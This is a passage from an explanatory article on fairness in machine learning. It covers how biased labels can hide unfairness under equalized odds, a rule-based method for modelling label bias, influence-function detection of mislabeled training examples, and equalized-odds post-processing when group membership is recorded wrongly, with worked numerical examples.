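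Checking against the recorded costs could have failed to reveal this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but a year's care costs $10,000 for the white patient and $7,000 for the black patient, who has less access to doctors. A programme that predicts both costs perfectly and enrols everyone with predicted costs above $8,000 will enrol only the white patient. It satisfies equalized odds because it makes no mistakes about whose costs exceed $8,000. Akpinar and colleagues use a similar case to warn that equalized odds can create an "illusion of fairness".

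A second measure can also have errors. Medical records miss more illness in groups that receive poorer care, so a comparison based on diagnoses may understate how sick black patients are. The comparison is still informative when it contradicts the first measure, as it did here. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends that designers look for several possible labels and choose the one least open to bias. A lender has fewer options because it cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

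Researchers can also create a second set of labels. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions*, argue that simulated bias is unlikely to capture the complexity of real decisions. They started with data on students' lives and exam results, then asked people to predict from the students' characteristics who would pass. They primed these participants in a way that led them to underrate male students. The dataset therefore has a biased label from human judgement and a fairer one from the exam. The exam results may still reflect earlier unfairness in the students' schooling.

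With both labels, a researcher can train a model on the biased predictions and test it on the exam results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) did this with data on 856 students. Standard fairness methods seemed to do better than the paper's own method when tested on the predictions, but did worse when tested on the exam results. An organisation that had only the predictions would have picked the wrong method.

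### Stating the bias explicitly

The method that performed best on the exam results, by Adriaensen and colleagues, asks the designer to describe how the bias works as a set of rules with probabilities, and does not impose a fairness standard. One rule might be that a loan officer wrongly turns down 25% of creditworthy applicants from a poor neighbourhood.

A neural network then estimates each applicant's true chance of being creditworthy, and the rules convert that estimate into the chance that the recorded label is positive. If the network estimates 80% for someone from that neighbourhood, the recorded label should be positive with probability 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Training adjusts the network until these converted chances fit the records. After training, the designer drops the rules and uses the network's estimate directly.

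The designer must know the 25% from elsewhere, because a recorded rate of 60% fits two cases equally well: a true rate of 80% with a quarter of positives mislabelled, and a true rate of 60% with no bias. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore rely on knowledge of the field, or on a small sample that has both biased and correct labels, instead of trying to learn the amount of bias and the true rates together.

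In a simulation with a true bias probability of 30%, the method was most accurate when the researchers assumed 30%, and small errors in that assumption had little effect on performance. The method could also preserve a real difference between groups, whereas the fairness methods in the comparison forced acceptance rates together. On the student data, the method did not fully match a model trained on the exam results, even when the amount of bias was known. The researchers think the data probably contain other biases that their rules left out.

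### Finding the wrong labels one by one

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) try to find individual mislabeled records. An influence function estimates how a model's error on one test example would change if a particular training example were given slightly more weight. A training example that pushes the model towards many mistakes gets a high score and may have the wrong label.

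The test used about 11,800 handwritten fours and nines, with 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. At one cut-off, the scores flagged nearly 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. That is more than 1,000 wrong labels and about 40 false alarms, few enough for a person to check easily.

Chest X-rays were much harder. The researchers relabelled 20% of the images showing fluid around the lungs as healthy. These images tended to have higher scores, but so did many correctly labelled images. Of the ten most harmful training images for one misdiagnosed patient, only three had been relabelled. The researchers suggest the model may not have learned the images well enough. They also simplified the calculation by using only the network's last layer.

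The method looks for training examples that cause mistakes on test data, so someone has to know which test predictions are wrong. If the prejudice in the training labels has also affected the test labels, the model will seem to be right when it repeats that prejudice. The experiments also changed labels at random and left most of them correct. If a manager undervalues nearly every woman who took a career break, the few correct labels for these women may look like the errors.

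### When the group is recorded wrongly

Checking equalized odds also requires knowing each person's group, which organisations often have to guess, as the Federal Reserve did for some people in its credit-score data. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern studied how wrong guesses affect Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. They assume that a person's group is sometimes recorded wrongly in the data used to set up the adjustment, but is correct when the bank applies it.

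Take the earlier bank whose yes-or-no model has a true positive rate of 80% in Group A and 50% in Group B, and a false positive rate of 20% in both. Suppose the data put a random 20% of each group in the wrong one. Each recorded group is then a mixture, so its true positive rate is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% for recorded Group A,

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% for recorded Group B.

The real gap of 30 points appears as 18 points in the recorded data. If the bank equalizes the recorded rates and then applies the adjustment to people's real groups, the results are as follows.

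| | No adjustment | Adjustment set with wrong groups | Adjustment set with correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Group A | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate, Group B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 67.5% | 65% |

The bank's data show equal error rates, but a gap of 10 points remains. The errors make the bank adjust too little, which leaves some unfairness and preserves some accuracy.

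An adjustment based on imperfect group data provably never widens either gap in error rates if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the model's predictions. The second, which allows for a lot of error, is that the share of Group A recorded as Group B and the share of Group B recorded as Group A are each below 100% and add up to no more than 100%, among positives and negatives separately. If either condition fails, the adjustment can make the classifier less fair.

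In a test with 1,885 people, the researchers predicted drug use and guessed gender from personality scores. The gender guesses were wrong for 40% of people. For amphetamines, the adjustment narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 8.5 percentage points to 7.6 and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates widened from 5.2 points to 7.3, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

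The more serious failure came on the Adult census data, when the researchers put errors in the group data only for people the model had misclassified, which breaks the first condition. The gap between groups grew sharply even at moderate error rates. A bank can't check the first condition without a sample of people whose real group it knows.
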